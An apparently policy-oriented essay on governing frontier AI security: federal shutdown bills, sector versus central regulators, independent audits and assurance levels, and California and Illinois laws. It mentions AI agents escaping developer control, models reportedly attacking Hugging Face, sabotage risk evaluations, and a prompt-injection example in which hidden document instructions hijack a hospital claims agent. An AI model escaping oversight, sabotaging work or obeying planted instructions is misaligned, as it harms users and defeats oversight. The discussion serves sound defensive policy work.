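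- A developer that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

Harm counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Poorly secured model weights would not justify an order unless the Secretary could connect them to harm on that scale. The rest of the Act would cover ordinary negligence, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

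Several other proposals would let the government stop a model. Senators were negotiating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

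Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would place evaluators inside the leading companies, much as the unsigned November proposal would place examiners there. A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

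| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, with expiry dates and court review | Went to two House committees on 23 July; no further action by September |
| Senate draft | Federal government | When it judges a model unsafe | Under negotiation in mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Introduced in the House in July |
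| Amodei's plan | Federal government | Risky training, plus a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | An outline for legislation |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Federal government, through a court | After showing the court an imminent catastrophic risk | A draft that Anthropic said in October it would partly rewrite |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that bill's progress. The Senate draft has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was still setting out principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier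 AI*, 2026). The bills already introduced face the same January deadline as the American AI Security Act.

The proposals also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to a different department. If Congress passed both unchanged, the two departments might dispute who was in charge at the start of the first emergency.

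Anthropic's position is also a little odd. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wanted in July an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release immediately, from the agency's first day. The bill that leaked in October would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a release. A court guards against a mistaken or political decision, but a judge may need days to understand a technical dispute, and an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control can do a lot in that time. The FRONTIER Act's approach of letting the government act first and defend itself afterwards seems better suited to such a case.

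### MITRE's case for the regulators that already exist

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, thinks a single AI agency would be a mistake. Its *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) argues that AI is, or soon will be, a basic part of most technology, so one agency would have to supervise cars, hospitals and banks, and would duplicate the work of regulators who know those industries better. MITRE would have each regulator cover AI in its own industry. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, already regulates some software as a medical device and could extend the same rules to software that uses AI.

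The argument for relying on existing regulators is most convincing when AI is one component of a larger product. The same image-recognition model might sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and a medical regulator is the right one to decide how many missed tumours are too many. MITRE adds that failures in complex software come much more often from parts interacting badly than from one part breaking, so an agency that examined only the model would miss these interactions. Before anyone deployed a system, MITRE would require an assurance case, a written argument with evidence that the system is acceptably secure for its intended use.

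MITRE treats AI that strengthens human wrongdoers differently. It wants the law to punish the person, with heavier penalties for greater harm. Investigators need evidence for this, so MITRE wants systems to be auditable, meaning that they keep records of who used them and for what. MITRE notes that AI acting on its own has to get in through the same openings as a human attacker, so it wants to strengthen the power grids and other vital systems that such an attack might target. It opposes restrictions on research towards more general AI, and it thinks limits on computing power would help America's adversaries if only some countries obeyed them.

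MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration, turned these ideas into specific proposals. Organisations would write an assurance plan for each AI system and update it as they found new risks. The president would order developers to make systems auditable and to disclose their training data. A National AI Center of Excellence would share lessons across sectors. MITRE had thus come to support a central body, though one that would coordinate and do research without regulating.

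A disgruntled engineer at a frontier developer could copy the weights of a newly trained model before it has been sold to anyone. At that point the model isn't part of a medical device, a car or a bank's software, so no sector regulator has a reason to inspect the developer. Even after a hospital buys access to the model, the medical regulator oversees how the hospital's product behaves, and inspecting the developer's servers would stretch its authority a long way. Audit records might help to catch the engineer, but whoever buys the stolen copy can run it with record-keeping switched off.

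MITRE's 2023 paper quotes another organisation's call for measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models, but MITRE's own recommendations don't include such measures. The 2024 memo comes closer. It proposes continuous test attacks on public and commercial AI infrastructure, though it doesn't propose giving anyone the power to make companies fix the weaknesses those attacks reveal.

The advice to strengthen likely targets has held up better. Stronger defences would have made Hugging Face safer against any attacker, human or AI. But this approach makes potential victims pay to defend themselves against models that a developer failed to contain, and it doesn't protect the weights. MITRE also expected in 2023 that AI acting on its own would be a less likely near-term danger than people misusing AI. The July 2026 attack makes that a weaker reason to leave developers unsupervised.

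MITRE's reasoning is therefore a strong argument against an agency for all AI, but a much weaker one against a small office for a handful of frontier developers. However, MITRE warned against rules that cover only the biggest companies, because smaller ones can build on openly published models. That concern matters little for weight theft, since nobody needs to steal published weights. A sensible division would leave the uses of AI to sector regulators and make one office responsible for the companies that train the most capable models.

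### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can begin when the regulator depends on those companies for money or information, or when its staff expect to work for them later. The body Hassabis proposes would be exposed to all three risks. Developers would provide most of its funds and many of its likely recruits, and it would at first consult them on the tests.

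Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rival executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the idea. They may sincerely want outside scrutiny, or they may expect to shape it. Advocacy groups are less trusting. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories insisted that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding standards.

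A captured AI security regulator would probably set the minimum standard at whatever the largest developers already do, rather than abolish its rules. Smaller rivals would then have to spend more, while the largest developers, whose model weights are most worth stealing, would change nothing.

Supporters of Hassabis's design can point to the independent experts on its board, the federal oversight, and the plan for the body to write its own secret tests once it has the skill. Industry funding is also less dangerous when the companies can't withhold it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the businesses it regulates, but Congress decides how large the budget is. The Commission also limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, and examiners inside AI companies would need a similar limit.

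Existing departments can be captured by industry as easily as new ones. The Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary, exists largely to promote American business. Because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, Congress split the two jobs in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That history favours a separate body, at least once the first rules are in place.

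### Finding the staff

A new office also has to hire staff, and the FRONTIER Act does little to help with that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill as introduced authorises no money for the office and no special salaries for technical experts, and it allows the office to charge only very limited fees. Yet within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to write rules for developers' plans, create a licensing system for private assessors and set up confidential incident reporting.

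An earlier draft, from June, relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The LessWrong post argues that replacing CAISI with a new office would make the deadlines harder to meet, but that CAISI is also unlikely to achieve much after the departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. The government has fewer security experts elsewhere too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

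These losses are a good reason to doubt that a new regulator would soon be competent. They cast even more doubt on MITRE's plan, which needs AI experts at every sector regulator, because a government that can't staff one office is unlikely to staff many. MITRE accepts that existing agencies would all have to add such expertise, and its 2024 memo mentions a shortage of people who could put auditability into practice.

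Governments can rebuild this capacity if they pay for it. In 2023 the UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute and offered technical staff more than the usual civil service salary. By 2024 the institute was testing frontier models before their release. Because the institute had no power to compel developers, its success shows that a state can hire the experts but doesn't show whether it can regulate with them.

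A new office could start with duties that need few people, such as the register, incident reports and a short list of minimum measures, and take on inspections as it hired more staff. Emergency powers are harder to postpone, because a crisis may come before the office is ready. Officials also need good judgement at short notice to use them well. Officials with more technical experience might have foreseen that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order about foreign users would make Anthropic switch off two models for everyone.

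## The case for independent audits

A government that can't hire enough security experts could require companies to pay for private ones. Independent firms would audit each frontier developer and report what they found. The state would still decide which companies need an audit and who may carry one out, but it wouldn't have to send its own engineers into every data centre. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

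Developers know the most about their own systems. Their engineers know which servers hold the weights, which old backup system nobody has replaced, and who still has access after changing jobs. An official who writes rules from outside may never learn these things. The developer is therefore in the best position to design its protection, and also to hide the faults in it. An audit uses the developer's knowledge but has an outsider check whether the company's account of its security is true.

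Publishing an account of a developer's defences wouldn't be enough. A complete account would help a thief, so the company has a good reason to keep it secret, and a careless company can give the same reason. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders often need expert help to interpret such details. An auditor can study the confidential evidence under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only a conclusion, much as financial auditors do.

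An auditor can also check a claim without the state choosing the technology behind it. Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can copy its weights. The auditor can test this claim regardless of whether the company relies on two approvals, special hardware or an isolated network. If the company later replaces one method with another, the legislature doesn't have to act. This avoids two of the main problems with technology mandates: outdated measures and shared flaws.

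There is some evidence that outside examiners find things developers miss. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which government institutes in the UK and the United States found safety problems in models, which the developers then fixed before release. But these were public bodies testing models, so the results are only indirect evidence that private firms would find weaknesses in a company's security. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless prefer private auditors, because governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology, and because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

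### How a frontier AI audit would work

The paper is the most detailed plan available, although several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits.

The auditor would verify the company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An audit of AI security would need to cover both information security, which includes theft of weights and sabotage of models, and unintended behaviour, which includes a model escaping its developer's control.

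An audit would also need to cover the whole company. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which a true finding about one part leads to a false conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine the public version of a model and miss an internal version with far wider permissions. The company might change its settings after the test, or combine two components that are safe separately but dangerous together. For weight theft, the most important error is to assume that a company is well defended because its product is. A developer may control access to its chatbot very carefully but leave the servers that store the weights exposed, and a thief who takes the weights does not need the chatbot. The auditor therefore has to examine the company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

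Auditors need access to things that companies normally keep secret. They may need a version of the model without its safeguards, to see the worst it could do if those safeguards failed. They may also need incident reports, meeting notes, interviews with staff, and records of how the company uses its computing power. A thief could steal secrets through an auditor who can see everything, so the paper proposes that auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and divide the most sensitive parts among members of the team. The company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare for the next ones. One system meant to protect both sides has had trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

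Auditors should choose their own methods for gathering evidence instead of just confirming the company's. They would write down their questions and criteria for success before seeing any results. They would repeat some of the company's own tests, attack its safeguards, and compare what staff say with the written rules. For example, to check a rule that every copy of the weights needs two approvals, an auditor might read the log, try to make a copy through an old backup system, and ask engineers what they do when an approver is on holiday. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

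The company would see the draft findings and could correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. An arbitrator could settle disputes. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. The company could also fix problems before the results came out. This is sensible because unfixed vulnerabilities should not be made public, but it may make the published result look better than the company's usual practice.

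The report would state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, how much confidence readers should have, and what the company should improve. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it was fair.

Auditors would list the facts that each conclusion depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and the conclusion would expire or go back for review when those facts changed. If a company moved its model's weights to a different cloud provider a week after a favourable report, the finding about storage would no longer hold. The auditor would examine things that change slowly, such as company culture, once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. Experts haven't yet agreed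 on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
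| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, and a limited set of documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
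| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, and checks on the hardware itself | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

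To check the rule requiring two approvals, for example, an AAL-1 auditor would read the rule and ask the staff responsible whether they follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor would examine a sample of past copies and try to break the rule. An AAL-3 auditor would see the records continuously and could look into any exception. At AAL-4, the auditor would consider that the company might have forged the records, and would use tamper-evident logs and hardware checks to find out.

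AAL-1 audits already exist. One of the first, according to the paper, was done by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and recommends that the most advanced developers reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-2 audit should catch negligence, selective reporting of test results, and basic security failures, but it could easily miss a determined effort to hide something.

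The top two levels aren't yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to know that the company had shown it everything. Somebody can carry model weights out of a data centre on a small storage device, and a single changed setting can disable a safeguard. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, which is hard to produce. Continuous monitoring also has to keep up with constantly changing systems, and giving monitors more access increases the damage a leak would do.

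AAL-4 needs further inventions, including hardware that can prove what it has run and record-keeping software that has been mathematically proved correct. Inspectors would also destroy some chips to look for tampering. In January 2026 the paper estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but it called both dates uncertain. Lawmakers who require audits in the next year or two should therefore expect them to expose careless companies, but not to reliably expose dishonest ones.

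### Private regulators and private verifiers

Clark and Hadfield would give private firms a larger role than auditors have. In their regulatory market, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, which writes detailed rules, inspects its clients and enforces the rules. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve those results and can revoke the licence of any that don't.

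For example, the government might decide that well-funded criminals should have almost no chance of stealing a frontier model's weights. One private regulator might require special hardware, and another might rely on very small teams and constant test attacks. Developers would prefer whichever cost them less, so private regulators would have a reason to invent cheaper ways to achieve the same protection.

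But developers would also prefer a lenient regulator, so lenient ones would win more business unless the government could detect their leniency. That is difficult when the risk is weight theft, because a theft may go unnoticed. The government would therefore have to arrange its own test attacks on a sample of developers. It would need fewer experts than a regulator that supervised every company directly, but they would have to be just as skilled.

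Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also favours private bodies but doesn't want the government to set security standards yet. Ball argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, that nobody knows what the best standards would be and that advanced AI will change what is possible and what is desirable. Officials who tried to write standards now would, in Ball's view, probably make security worse. Ball therefore sees it as partly a strength that the laws in California and New York let developers write their own safety plans, and considers it a more serious weakness that nobody checks whether developers follow these plans.

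Ball compares AI audits to audits of company accounts. If the law required Walmart to publish its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to believe it. Private firms audit public companies for fees that Ball estimates at less than 0.1% of revenue on average. An incident from early 2026 shows why AI might need something similar. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the campaign group The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own safety policy and therefore California law. People argued about the allegation online because no trusted body could settle it.

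Outside verification might not need a new law, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hadn't passed. Ball accepts that high costs might keep new companies out of the market, that the industry might capture the verifiers, or that verification might become a box-ticking exercise. Ball also discloses an unpaid advisory role at Brundage's institute and a small stake in an AI insurance company.

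The comparison with accounting is a better argument for verification than for waiting for standards. Financial auditors check companies against detailed accounting principles, which a private board writes under government oversight. Frontier developers have no equivalent. Ball expects the verifiers to help develop standards over time. That is plausible for defences against foreign intelligence services, on which even RAND's experts disagreed, but less persuasive for basic measures such as multifactor login. Experts already agree on those, and it is hard to see how requiring them would make security worse.

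### California requires disclosure and Illinois adds audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

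In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed them in response to opposition, according to a later committee analysis. Ball thinks this was probably for the best, because the clauses didn't specify who would perform the audits, what qualifications the auditors would need or who would supervise them. SB 53 still makes it illegal for a developer to break its published promises, but it makes nobody responsible for regularly checking whether one has.

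*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law matter elsewhere too. Illinois has already borrowed much of the law. Its SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

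The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and their group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

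The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, which requires a company to publish its framework, follow it, and explain how it approaches ten subjects. One is the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Another is the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

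The Act gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. The company may make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take their notes off-site. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

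Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why. The state emergency agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted version. These redactions are a serious limitation for AI security because the company may remove findings about weaknesses in its defences, so the state's copy could show little about how well the company protects its weights.

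A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the revenue of the companies covered. Only the attorney general can sue. Under the reporting rules, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign state could steal a developer's most valuable model without the developer having to tell Illinois.

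Other states have taken a less demanding approach. California's SB 813, signed by Governor Newsom in 2026, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations. These organisations must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to take certain steps on selecting and regulating them, according to a CalMatters summary of the bill. An earlier version would have created a commission to write voluntary safety standards (*Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, also from McNerney's office).

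A companion measure, AB 1405, covers auditors. Under the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, auditors would enrol with the state and keep their clients' information confidential, with exceptions such as subpoenas and official inquiries. Legislators later amended it to fit with SB 813. Virginia's HB 797 also deals with independent verification. Voluntary schemes like California's may help build a supply of competent auditors before Illinois's duty begins, but developers with something to hide can choose not to take part.

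### Evaluators chosen by the state

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a much stronger California bill, AB 1. It would place evaluators inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign the evaluators, so companies couldn't choose lenient ones. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill responds partly to the attack on Hugging Face, because it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

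The bill would also let the state's emergency services office suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An evaluator who found a serious weakness could therefore alert an office that could act immediately. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the company might publish its report weeks after the audit ended, and the attorney general would then have to go to court.

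Evaluators who stay at a company would have the continuous view that AAL-3 requires, but they would still lack some of the tools. For example, a second bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk. But Brundage and colleagues consider it technically difficult to account for computing power reliably, and auditors at the lower levels will probably have to accept the company's figures.

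Federal law may override these state rules. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that has not been formally introduced, would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for the first three years after its enactment. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements, and Illinois's audits might be vulnerable for the same reason. How much oversight would be lost depends on what replaced the state rules. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, for instance, would have the Commerce Department license private assessors, so Congress could replace the states' audits with a national system instead of abolishing them.

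### When a weak policy passes

The main objection to these laws is that they let developers write the policies they are judged by. Bauer-Kahan said that developers under SB 53 "will be defining their own safety protocols", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by announcing that it did almost nothing about these risks because it considered them unimportant. It could also abandon a promise just by publishing a new policy.

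Illinois added an auditor without fully solving this problem. Its Act lists the subjects a company's framework must cover but doesn't set a minimum level of protection for the weights. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these govern how to conduct an audit, not how many people should have access to a model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted audit criteria. A company that weakens its framework must publish a justification, but it has 30 days to do so, and the weaker protection may already be in use by then.

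Audits could make security policies worse by encouraging developers to write them vaguely. A developer that promises to let no more than fifty people use its weights directly risks a penalty if an auditor finds fifty-one, while one that promises "appropriate access controls" risks very little. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to remove numbers from their policies before the first audit. A company with a vaguer policy could then receive a cleaner report, which customers might mistake for proof that its security was better.

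Such audits would still have some use. They would make it harder for a company with a strong policy to ignore its own commitments, and published policies let outsiders see which developers promise the least. But the audits would put the least pressure on the companies that most need to improve, so supporters have proposed several ways to provide a better standard.

The simplest standard for an audit is a general requirement of reasonableness. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, according to ARI. New York later amended the Act. An auditor applying such a standard could fail a company that did almost nothing. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether it is reasonable to spend hundreds of millions of dollars resisting a foreign intelligence service, and the company would prefer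 the auditor who thought it wasn't.

Another remedy is for the government to set the level of risk it will accept and let private bodies work out how to stay below it, much as in Clark and Hadfield's market. Brundage and colleagues mention this approach without endorsing it. The approach leaves companies free to choose their methods, but for weight theft the auditor would have to estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened. A small change in the assumptions could turn a failure into a pass.

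The paper endorses an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The new body would be a private non-profit organisation whose standards needed government approval. It could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditing firms that did poor work. It could revise its standards faster than a legislature, so it would be well suited to deciding what auditors should expect of developers as attacks change. But creating it would probably require legislation, and the first audits in Illinois are due to start in little more than a year.

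Buyers could apply pressure sooner. The paper suggests that governments require an audit, at a stated assurance level, before they buy AI services for health or defence. To help buyers judge security, the auditor could report separately on whether the company followed its policy and how strong that policy was. The auditor might find that a developer kept all its promises but that they met only RAND's second security level. Developers that don't sell to the government could ignore its purchasing rules, though a public grade might still matter to their insurers and other customers.

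For basic security, the most practical remedy is a short list of compulsory measures, such as multifactor login and central storage of the weights. An auditor could then fail a company that lacked them, whatever its own policy allowed, and use more judgement about defences on which experts disagree. One expert in CIO Dive said that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. A compulsory list gives up part of the original case for audits, since the state would have to choose some of the technology. But it would choose only measures that most experts already support, and the company and its auditor could still work out the rest.

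## The case for leaving security to the companies

Even a short list of compulsory security measures, enforced by an audit, takes up the time of the people who defend a developer's systems. Only a few engineers may understand how the company stores its model weights, and an auditor may need to interview them when they should be investigating a suspicious login. Opponents of mandates and compulsory audits would leave these engineers to their work, because they think developers already have strong reasons to protect their weights.

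Leaving security to the companies is part of a wider view of technology policy. Roughly, this view holds that companies should be free to try things, and the law should respond to actual harm rather than feared harm. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, name Adam Thierer among the libertarian writers who would let the market handle AI. A careless developer would still pay for its mistakes through lost customers, lawsuits and insurance premiums.

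### What a developer stands to lose

A developer recovers the cost of training a model by selling access to it. Someone who sells access to a stolen copy has to cover only the running costs and can charge much less. The developer may also lose investors, who will wonder whether the next model will be stolen too. By comparison, the $3 million penalty that Illinois can impose for a repeated violation of its audit law adds almost nothing to the developer's incentive to protect its models.

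The company can also act quickly. If an engineer finds on Monday that an old backup system lets people copy weights without approval, the company can shut it down on Tuesday without first checking whether the change still satisfies a regulation. Since RAND's experts disagreed about how to stop the strongest attackers, there is also some value in letting four developers each try a different design.

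Companies have more incentive to protect their models from commercial thieves than from states, which are the hardest attackers to stop. A criminal group that resells a stolen model competes with its developer. But a foreign intelligence service that quietly uses a copy to look for flaws in other countries' networks takes no customers, and the developer may never notice a loss.

Incentives to protect a model also compete with incentives to release it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing. If the report is right, staff awareness of the risk wasn't enough to make the company act on it.

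A separate argument is that compliance costs too much, but this is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for other companies. A legal review or an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the burden is heavier for small companies. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at most $600,000, about 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. The objection would matter much more if legislators extended the same duties to small companies that build products on other people's models.

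### When unclear law discourages monitoring

Existing law may already make security worse. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre generally sceptical of heavy regulation, argued this in 2026 comments to NIST on the security of AI agents. ICLE calls the problem the "Telemetry Paradox", telemetry being the records a system produces about its own activity. To notice that someone has hijacked an agent, a company needs detailed records of what the agent read and which tools it used. Those records also contain other people's data, and the company often can't tell in advance whether the law allows it to keep them.

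One of ICLE's examples is a hospital that uses an agent to process insurance claims. An attacker might hide instructions to the agent in a document, and the hospital can detect this only if it logs the agent's reasoning and actions. But the log may capture patients' health information, which American privacy law requires hospitals to keep to the minimum necessary. If some patients are European, EU data protection law may also apply.

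American communications law creates a different difficulty. The Wiretap Act covers intercepting messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act covers access to stored messages. Congress wrote these laws for separate messages, but an agent copies data between systems continuously, so a lawyer may not know which Act applies to a log of its work. The log may also include a message from someone who has no relationship with the company.

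ICLE adds that regulators can punish a company for monitoring too little or for keeping too much data. The Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. The Rite Aid case doesn't fit the point well, because the complaint was about how the company watched its customers, not about failing to monitor its own systems. The Drizly order is more relevant, since security teams often want to keep old records in case they later discover an intrusion.

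ICLE uses a model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb to explain how legal risk affects spending. Let *v* be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, *L* its loss from a breach, and *S* the probability that remains after it spends *z*. The company's net benefit is (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If each dollar spent on monitoring also adds 20 cents of legal risk, the last dollar has to prevent $1.20 of loss, so the company stops sooner.

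Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of security measures, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights and would itself lose $2 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, so it should spend at most $37 million. If the theft would also cost other people $20 billion, the total expected loss is $1.1 billion and the ceiling rises to about $400 million. The model supports ICLE's complaint about unclear law, but it also shows that a developer's sensible spending can fall far short of what the public would want.

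ICLE's evidence comes mainly from other fields. It cites research in which firms' investment responded about half as strongly to demand in the first year when uncertainty was high as when it was low, but it has no data on companies cutting back their logs of AI agents. The effect is plausible, though it probably isn't the only reason for poor monitoring. In 27 Singapore enforcement cases that ICLE describes, logging and monitoring were among the controls that companies failed most often, and formally adopting a security standard did not prevent such gaps.

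Legal uncertainty is a reason to clarify the law, but that doesn't require less regulation. ICLE asks NIST to define the telemetry that security requires and to publish guidance for settings such as hospitals, banks and workplaces. It prefers these shared definitions to prescriptive mandates. A mandate could also settle whether companies may keep logs, by requiring them to, if it is well drafted. The EU's AI Act makes organisations that use high-risk systems keep logs for at least six months, but only as far as data protection law allows, so they still have to work out what they may keep.

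### The federal approach in 2026

The Trump administration also dislikes mandates. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published in March, warns against reducing cyber defence to a "costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response". It promises to simplify cybersecurity rules so that companies can keep up with new threats. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) describes this as one of the clearest breaks with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which called for more privacy and cybersecurity laws.

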